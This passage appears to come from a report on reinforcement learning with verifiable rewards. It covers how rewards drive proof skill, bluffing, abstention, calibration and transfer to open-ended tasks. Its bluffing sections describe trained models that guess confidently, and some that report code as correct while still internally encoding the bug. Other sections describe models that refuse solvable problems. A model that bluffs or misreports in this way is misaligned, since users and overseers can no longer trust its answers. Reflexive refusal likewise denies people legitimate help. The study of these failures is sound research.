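| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are four points apart on final answers and 48 points apart on proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but a gap that wide suggests that proofs depend on something besides skill at final answers. Skill at proofs probably still comes partly from transfer. Shao and colleagues observe that the best formal provers benefited from advances in ordinary-language reasoning that were not tuned for theorem proving.

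The evidence for new graders comes mostly from DeepSeek, the only one of the three developers to explain how it scored proofs in training. Hsu's remark about grading suggests that OpenAI did something comparable. Even DeepSeek's results don't isolate the grader's effect, because Shao and colleagues didn't report a matching model trained equally long on final answers alone.

More computing also helped. OpenAI increased its model's thinking time from minutes to hours, and Shao and colleagues cite work by Huang and Yang in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad by checking and refining its own solutions. The same model scored 31.5% without such help, so it already had at least some of the ability.

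Outsiders can't tell whether Lean was used in training the models behind the strongest results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an earlier set of results, in which the model found each argument first and then formalized it. This shows how OpenAI checked the finished proofs, but the reward in training could have come from Lean, a model grader, final answers or some mixture. To separate the explanations, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with the same amount of compute, some on final answers alone and some with a proof grader, and then have people grade the proofs they produce.

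Proofs were also well suited to building a grader. Alex Wei told Scientific American that people can agree fairly easily on whether a proof is correct but would disagree more about a poem. DeepSeek's method starts from experts' scores, so it needs experts who mostly agree on what score a piece of work should get.

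## Does training on answerable questions make models bluff?

Training on answerable questions can make a model bluff, or answer confidently without good grounds, if the reward also gives no credit for "I don't know". Nearly every task in a filtered suite has a reference answer, partly because developers remove ambiguous and incomplete problems. A 0/1 reward then gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam with no credit for blanks, where an unsure student does best by guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

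### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a model is 20% sure of its answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing still scores higher on average if the model is only 1% sure, so abstaining (declining to give a definite answer) is never the better choice.

GRPO turns this difference into a change in behaviour. Suppose three of eight rollouts end in "I don't know" and the other five are guesses, one of them right. The right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the algorithm discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If all five guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero, so nothing discourages the guessing.

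A penalty for wrong answers changes the sums. If a wrong answer costs λ, a model with confidence p earns

p − λ(1 − p)

on average by answering, and still earns 0 by abstaining. Answering is therefore better only when p > λ/(1 + λ):

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the model that is 20% sure loses 0.6 on average by guessing. In the group of eight, the right guess now gets +1.98, each wrong guess −0.90, and each "I don't know" +0.54.

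Developers create the incentive to bluff by selecting only tasks that have answers and using a reward that gives no credit for abstaining. Changing either choice would help. If the suite included questions with no answer and treated "I don't know" as the correct response to them, even a 0/1 reward would sometimes favour abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, not just reinforcement learning, leads models to give false answers, and would do so even if the training text had no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. They also blame benchmarks, most of which give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, which gives developers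 a reason not to train models to stop guessing.

### Abstention after each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recognize questions they shouldn't answer. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others don't make clear what the user wants or leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers made three of the datasets from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

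A language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Lambert and colleagues released copies of the Tülu 3 model from each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could test the stages separately. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses mostly raised recall. For questions with a missing detail, however, recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. The RLVR stage then reduced abstention. Results from the larger, 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these.

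RLVR therefore caused some of the harm, but an earlier stage had already made the model worse at noticing missing details. The comparison also can't show which feature of RLVR was responsible, because RLVR introduced both answerable tasks and a reward function that gave no credit for abstaining.

The best-known figure from *AbstentionBench*, a 24% average drop in abstention after training for reasoning, is weaker evidence about RLVR. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that it comes from only two pairs of models. Both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, learned by imitating another model's written reasoning rather than through RLVR. They may have picked up the habit of always answering from a model trained by RLVR.

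When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse, depending on the dataset. The reasoning often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer. Instructions describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more. The models could evidently abstain more than they did by default, but the researchers doubt that instructions fix the underlying problem.

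### Adding questions that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of task selection by changing the mixture of problems while keeping a 0/1 reward. They started with about 40,000 contest problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, referring to something the problem never mentioned, or removing the question. It could leave a problem unchanged if no edit would be plausible.

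In one problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 to some limit on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version doesn't say that the numbers start at 1. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits a list from 27 to 44, but the problem gives no reason to choose that list over many others.

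Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, first on solvable problems alone and then with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. A response earned a reward of 1 only if it correctly answered a solvable problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one.

Standard training reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases, though the rates had been low to begin with. One 7-billion-parameter model, for example, went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%. The 10% mixture then made a large difference to three of the four models:

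| Model | Word problems: standard | Word problems: 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: standard | Factual questions: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The figures are refusal rates on unanswerable questions. The rate for the smallest model, which specializes in mathematics, barely changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

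The reward rule was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the choice of tasks. Suppose the model estimates a chance u that a problem has no answer, and has a chance p of solving it if it has one. Guessing earns (1 − u)p on average and "I don't know" earns u, so abstaining is better once u exceeds p/(1 + p). If p is 20%, the threshold is one in six.

Adding too many unanswerable problems can make a model abstain too often. If half the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, abstaining on everything earns the most reward. In the experiment, a half-and-half mixture lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%. The 10% mixture usually lowered accuracy by five points or less, although some models lost up to ten points on a set of 40 contest problems.

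The results on factual questions are striking because the added training problems were all mathematics. But Shi and colleagues tested no answerable factual questions, so a refusal rate of 99% could mean that the model recognizes impossible questions or that it now refuses most questions outside mathematics. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training data and found that o3-mini had made the change correctly in only 87% of cases. Some of the remaining problems were probably still solvable, and training would have rewarded the model for refusing them.

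### Paying for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did the reverse. They trained on answerable questions from medical entrance exams and changed the reward. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a fixed amount that they varied between runs. With an abstention reward of a, answering pays when p > (1 + a)/2. The table compares this break-even point with the behaviour of two small models, IBM's Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion):

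| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite: "I don't know" | Qwen: "I don't know" | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 55.7% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 48.0% | 10.3% |

The first row matches the arithmetic. The questions have four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and abstaining for a reward of −0.5 is never better than guessing. The arithmetic also helps explain why Granite abstained so much more than Qwen. Before training, Granite answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 67.5%. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones gets the most reward by abstaining on every question once the break-even point is above its average accuracy. Granite did abstain on every question when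 the break-even point was 65%.

Changing the reward didn't work on mathematics problems without answer options. Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of these before training, so the response almost never appeared among the eight rollouts and GRPO had nothing to reinforce. After training, it never abstained. In a second attempt, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong.

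They describe this as a good trade because the original model got 54% wrong. But the version that went straight to reinforcement learning, with a somewhat different reward, got 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that version, teaching abstention lowered wrong answers by 8 percentage points and correct answers by 31. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the drop in correct answers is large.

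### Paying for accurate confidence

A developer can also have the model give an answer together with a confidence, and reward it for getting both right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. A model that is 20% sure and says so earns 0.04 on average. If it claims to be certain, it earns −0.6. Stating the true probability p always earns the most, p² on average, and since p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

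Damani and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with this reward and another with a plain 0/1 reward, on the same 20,000 questions about short passages. They had removed some or all of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions. They then measured each model's calibration error, which is 0 when stated confidence perfectly matches actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
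|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the 0/1 reward, the model's calibration error was lower on the first kind of question and higher elsewhere. Both errors match those of a model that always claims to be certain: 100% minus 63% accuracy is 37 points, and 100% minus 53.9% is about 46. Its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The lower error therefore came from answering more questions correctly, without any improvement in telling which answers were right.

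Both models were trained on the same questions, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference between them. The comparison somewhat favours the Brier version, because it practised stating its confidence during training, while the other model first had to do so in the test. The Brier version also still answers every question, so a person or program has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on.

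The experiments show that a developer can reduce bluffing either by adding unanswerable problems or by changing the reward. Adding unanswerable problems mainly teaches a model to notice that a question is defective. If the model is sure that a problem has an answer but doesn't know what it is, the 0/1 reward still favours a guess. Rewarding abstention or accurate confidence deals with that case directly.

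### When a training run ends in bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tried to predict from a model's success rate before training whether it would learn to bluff. In one task, a model had to say whether a Python function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the function failed, and a program checked the input. If it answered "correct", it received a fixed reward b without any check, as happens in practice when tests miss a bug.

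On a buggy function, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for the bug earns r if the model finds a valid input, which it does with probability p, so it earns pr on average. Looking should therefore win when pr/b is above 1. One 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before training, and b was 0.3, so r had to be above about 0.41. The results after 100 steps were:

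| Reward for a valid input (r) | pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model stopped reporting bugs almost completely before it began to recover. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the dip to the correct functions, which taught the model to answer "correct" and, early in training, led it to give that answer for buggy functions too. When they trained on buggy functions alone, the dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model called every correct function buggy. Training on tasks where one verdict is always right leads a model to give that verdict everywhere, much as training only on solvable problems leads it to treat every problem as solvable.

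Across the code task, a logic task and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Below 1, the outcome could depend on whether the model improved at the honest task before it stopped attempting it. In the logic task, all four runs at 0.95 recovered when a checker decided which attempts to reward. Four matching runs that rewarded attempts at random, with the same initial average reward, all collapsed.

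The collapsed models in the logic task still encoded the difference between the two kinds of case after they had stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training, and it could still separate the cases after the collapse. This is why they call the behaviour bluffing.

They also tested penalties for wrong answers on school mathematics, using a model that was right 70% of the time. The formula for λ puts the break-even penalty at 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Above that, the model can learn to say "I don't know" to problems it could solve, which is the opposite of bluffing. This happened in two runs with a penalty of about 9. A run with a penalty of about 3 kept answering, which fits the general finding that training can still work when the penalty is slightly on the wrong side of the threshold.

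The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code result comes from a single run. The researchers also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they calculate that dividing by it would move the threshold.

### False statements behind correct answers

Training on answerable questions can teach a model to repeat falsehoods even when its final answer is right. Suppose a model asked for the highest mountain writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects the mistake, and then correctly answers Everest. GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same positive advantage, including the tokens in the false sentence about Arizona.

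In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) looked for this effect in six open models trained on factual questions. They extracted false statements from rollouts with correct answers, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tested whether later versions of the model chose the false statement more often. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average, but by only 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.

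Models retained retracted statements about as well as unretracted ones. The effect was strongest for hard questions, perhaps because a rare correct rollout gets a larger advantage. After training had reinforced the false statement, the models were 7.23 points less likely to pick "None of the above" when it was correct. A small penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the main effect by only about half a point. Choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the figures don't show how often the models would repeat these errors in conversation.

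Adding unanswerable questions or rewarding abstention would not directly prevent this, because the grade would still depend only on the final response. Checking each statement in the reasoning might prevent it, but Atmakuru and Goyal warn that such checks would be expensive and could penalize a model for considering a wrong idea and rejecting it.

### Evidence on newer models

Researchers were still studying the effect on abstention in autumn 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining, and that they keep reasoning after identifying the missing information. It proposes a GRPO reward that encourages models to check efficiently whether a task contains everything they need.

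It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 bluff for the reasons described here. The closed models in *AbstentionBench* were GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the controlled training experiments used small open models. Developers of newer systems may already reward abstention or include unanswerable questions. Running *AbstentionBench* on those systems would show how often they answer when they shouldn't. Tracing the cause to RLVR would require checkpoints from before and after that stage, which Lambert and colleagues released for Tülu.

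## Do the gains carry over to open-ended tasks?

Gains from verifiable tasks carry over only partly to open-ended ones. When Yin and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics alone, its score on general requests rose sharply, but only to about half the score achieved by training directly on such requests. The leading developers train larger models on more varied tasks, and people disagree about how much further their gains spread. This is one of the two questions Toner raises in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*.

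Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He gave no measurements, but argued by analogy with pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and its improvement on fiction carried over little to other kinds of text. Generalization appeared with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the internet. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. In his view, developers add training environments for variety, much as they add text to pretraining, rather than to teach every skill separately.

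Amodei puts the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. About half of his remaining doubt concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he expects that many gains will have carried over to these tasks, but not enough.

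Patel objected that people get good at tasks whether or not they can verify the results, so a forecast that depends on verification suggests that models don't generalize well. He also asked why companies build environments to teach models particular programs, such as Slack, if models will soon learn new tools as they use them. Sceptics like him expect models' abilities to stay close to the tasks they were trained on.

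The disagreement is partly about how many verifiable tasks a model needs to practise to improve as much as it would from one task of the kind people want. In a forum discussion, *Is there a 'generalization barrier' between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks*, one commenter guessed, without data, that the number is 3 to 10 for closely related tasks, such as solving olympiad problems and judging which of two proofs is clearer. For less closely related tasks, no number may be enough.

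### Transfer between mathematics, code and puzzles

Transfer is easiest to measure between subjects that a program can score. For *Magistral*, Mistral trained copies of a 24-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone or on code alone, and tested both on both subjects:

| Training | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 22.7% |
| Mathematics only | 62.5% | 38.3% |
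| Code only | 49.7% | 42.7% |

Training on mathematics raised the code score by 15.6 points, more than three quarters of the 20-point gain from training on code. Training on code raised the mathematics score by a little over half as much as training on mathematics did.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result with smaller models. They used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model and an "instruct" version already trained to follow instructions. The training problems included DeepScaleR, a general mathematics collection, and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once.

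| Starting model and training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, none | 56.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 9.1% |
| Base, DeepScaleR | 76.0% | 82.0% | 39.2% | 24.1% |
| Base, Countdown | 67.2% | 23.8% | 35.4% | 21.1% |
| Instruct, none | 69.0% | 82.9% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| Instruct, DeepScaleR | 72.6% | 78.1% | 53.6% | 27.3% |
| Instruct, Countdown | 72.4% | 79.9% | 61.2% | 26.8% |

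Mathematics training improved the puzzle scores and lowered the average code score in every run. But the base model trained on DeepScaleR gained 12 points on HumanEval while losing 26 on MBPP. Both benchmarks ask for short Python programs, so both scores should have fallen if the model had become worse at programming. The researchers put three worked examples in each MBPP prompt and none in the HumanEval prompts, so the model may have become worse at handling prompts that contain worked examples.

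Format also affected transfer in the other direction. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on code, its MATH500 score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%. They inspected its outputs and found that inconsistent formatting had stopped the grading program from extracting correct answers. After the same training, the instruct version's score rose from 69% to 72%. Some apparent failures of transfer therefore occur because the model didn't present its answer in a form the verifier could read. A user might still understand the answer, but a model that has become rigid about format may cause other problems.

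Training on a narrow format can also damage a specific skill. The instruct model's score on Countdown, a number game, fell from 24.4% to 2.5% after training on a set of logic puzzles. The researchers suspect that the puzzles' fixed format constrained how the model approached Countdown.

Mistral found no such damage when it tested abilities outside its mathematics and code suite. After training, the larger Magistral model's score rose from 87.2% to 87.4% on an internal test of function calling (using software tools) and from 86.8% to 87.4% on instruction following. Although the model had trained only on text, its score rose by 5 points to 70% on MMMU, a set of questions about images, and by 12 points to 52.1% on a harder version that puts the question itself in the image. The largest improvements came on science questions that need reasoning in words. These results show that training on a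 narrow suite doesn't have to weaken a model's existing abilities, but none of the tests involved open-ended writing or advice.

### Questions about law, medicine and finance

Transfer becomes less reliable when the new subject calls for a different kind of reasoning. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models with the models their developers had started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. For each group of benchmarks, they calculated the change in accuracy as

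Δ = Σ N·R·(A_after − A_before) / Σ N·R,

where N is the number of questions in a benchmark, R is how many times the researchers ran it, and A is accuracy. A benchmark with many questions therefore counts for more than one with few.

On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere, but results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other subjects. Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, gained 30.1 points in its own domain and lost 23.3 outside it. If the average counts all 18 models equally, this model alone accounts for 1.3 of the 3.19 points lost.

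These models also differed in their data, algorithms and settings, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, code, or questions that need specialist knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge questions helped with mathematics and code, though gains in one specialist subject carried over poorly to others. The pattern held when the researchers changed the algorithm, trained for longer, or used a Llama model.

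Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code proceed by definite logical steps, while a legal or financial question may involve interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. Missing knowledge may be another reason, since practising algebra won't teach a model about a drug interaction it needs to know to answer a question.

All these benchmarks have definite answers, so the study shows that gains can fail to carry over even between tasks a verifier could score. The lack of an answer key therefore can't be the only obstacle to transfer.

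### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Some of the narrowness that people attribute to mathematics training comes from the training method. Developers often teach reasoning by having a model imitate a stronger model's written solutions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that this harms other abilities much more than reinforcement learning does.

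To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index. For each group of benchmarks g, it starts from the average relative gain:

ΔR_g = average of (score after − score before) / (score before).

The index then divides this by the relative gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math.

Huan and colleagues used an index that compares a model's gains in other groups of tasks with its gains in mathematics. If mathematics scores double on average and another group's scores rise by half, that group's index is 50. A negative index means that the other group's scores fell while mathematics scores rose. They calculated the index for "other reasoning", which includes science, code and planning, and for "non-reasoning", which includes conversational questions and following instructions. In an audit of more than 20 models, those trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices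 than those trained by imitation. The imitation-trained models often had negative indices for non-reasoning tasks.

The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and another to imitate correct solutions that a larger Qwen model wrote in its "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning.

| Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
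|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Both copies learned roughly the same amount of mathematics, but the copy trained by imitation lost much of its ability to follow instructions. For non-reasoning tasks, the index was 29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after imitation.

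The raw scores are better evidence than the index, because dividing by a low starting score exaggerates some gains. The rise from 10.0% to 28.2% on CoQA counts as a gain of 182%, and without CoQA the index of 29.3 would be about 5. A third copy, which imitated solutions written with thinking mode off, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning even though it became worse at code. The index was this high because the copy's planning score rose from 10.7% to 69.3% and its small gain in mathematics made the denominator small.

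Huan and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the model from its original behaviour. On IFEval, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for the copy that imitated solutions that left out the thinking. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning copy ranked 14 tokens differently from the base model. The copy that had imitated long reasoning ranked 158 differently, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Reinforcement learning probably moves the model less because it trains the model on its own attempts, whereas imitation pushes it towards text from another source.

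A model that writes poorly after training on mathematics may therefore do so because it was trained by imitation. But Huan and colleagues scored every task by accuracy, so their experiment can't show how well reinforcement learning transfers to open-ended work.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

RLVR and RLHF differ both in which prompts the model sees and in what earns a reward, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base many times with the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts per run, drawn from three pools:

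- **Math:** competition problems with reference answers.
- **Web:** questions with reference answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history.
- **Chat:** open-ended requests, such as help with planning a school science project. Only 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics.

A rule-based verifier scored the Math answers, and a model-based verifier scored the Web answers. In other runs, a reward model scored responses to prompts from any of the pools.

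| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half Math, half Chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
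| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All the trained versions score nearly the same on mathematics, but their scores for open-ended requests on AlpacaEval 2 range from 29.9 to 61.2. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the improvement wasn't just due to tidier answers. Training with a verifier did slightly better on the hardest contest problems, averaging 14.3% on three years of the AIME, compared with 11.7% after chat training.

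Transfer in the other direction occurred but was limited. The AlpacaEval score was 31.3 points lower after training on mathematics with a verifier than after training on chat with a reward model. Replacing the verifier with a reward model on the same mathematics problems closed only 4.4 points of that gap, and then switching to chat prompts closed the other 26.9. When the model was trained on the more varied Web questions, the same change of reward added 12.7 points. A reward model evidently helps more when good responses can differ in something besides the final answer.

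The table has no results for chat prompts with a verifier, because those prompts have no reference answers and Yin and colleagues couldn't train on them that way. Developers who rely on verifiers therefore can't use the prompts that made the largest difference in this study.

More verifiable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 230,000 Web questions with a verifier, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, while a model trained on only 1,000 chat prompts with a reward model scored 34.8. The two training recipes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that no fixed amount of verifiable data can replace a given amount of chat data. It's also some evidence against the idea that variety alone produces transfer, since the Web questions covered many subjects. However, they all had short answers, and Amodei was describing a much wider range of tasks.

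The order of training also affected the result. A model trained on mathematics first and chat second reached 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. When chat came first, the later mathematics training lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. A developer who finishes with a long stage of RLVR may therefore undo some earlier progress on open-ended requests.

### Learning to answer requests at all

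Much of the rise in the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 may come from the model learning to complete its answer and stop, rather than from better advice or writing. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the untrained model's responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics. Most of the AlpacaEval gain also came in the first five passes through the mathematics problems, which brought the score to 27.2. Ten more passes raised it only to 29.9. When the model was trained on chat prompts with a reward model, the score rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same period.

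Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training it on chat with a reward model raised the score to 35.1. The large transfer seen in the Qwen model was therefore almost absent in this one. However, the Llama model also gained little in mathematics, going from 43.6% to 46.8% on MATH500, so there may have been less improvement to transfer.

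The advantage of chat training held in several checks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics with a verifier and 63.6 after training on chat with a reward model. The two 4-billion-parameter versions were still 14 points apart on Arena-Hard after its correction for length and formatting. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked the chat-trained version highest, but the gap on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13.

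That change shows how much the scores depend on the judge. The reward model and the judge both estimate which response people would prefer, so some of chat training's advantage may come from biases the two models share. No people rated the responses. The experiment used models of at most 8 billion parameters and 5,000 prompts per run, without extended reasoning or agent tasks. The researchers repeated only one training configuration with a different random seed, though its scores changed by no more than 2.1 points on all but one benchmark.

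### Reasoning before an open-ended answer

RLVR usually teaches a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. People also plan essays and emails before writing them, so this habit might help with open-ended tasks. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that it does help, provided that developers train the model to reason about these tasks.

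Their method combines parts of RLVR and RLHF:

1. The model receives a real user request, such as one for a meal plan.
2. It writes its reasoning and then a response.
3. A reward model scores the response without seeing the reasoning.
4. GRPO uses the score to update both the reasoning and the response.

They used about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. In most runs, they first taught the models the format by having them imitate 6,000 examples, each with simulated reasoning and a response written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each model, they also trained a matching version that answered directly.

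Reasoning improved chat performance in every matched pair. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks when it reasoned first and 35.8 when it answered directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.2 with reasoning and 31.8 without. In a smaller human evaluation, people also preferred a Llama model that reasoned over its counterpart that didn't. After training, the best model tended to list the constraints in a request, group related ideas, and go back to revise earlier parts of its plan.

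Models that had learned to reason from mathematics did much worse. Bhaskar and colleagues reported that these models trailed by 10 to 25 points on an average of the three chat benchmarks and one for creative writing, though the gaps between individual pairs of models ranged from 5 to 46 points. At least two of the four mathematics-trained models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which makes them a poor test of RLVR because Huan and colleagues found that imitation can cause damage that reinforcement learning does not.

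SimpleRL-Zoo gives a fairer comparison, because its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics without prior imitation. The table compares it with a version that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on chat, also without imitation, from the same kind of Qwen base model:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench (chat) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard 2 (chat) | Creative writing | Average |
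|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 | −5.1 |
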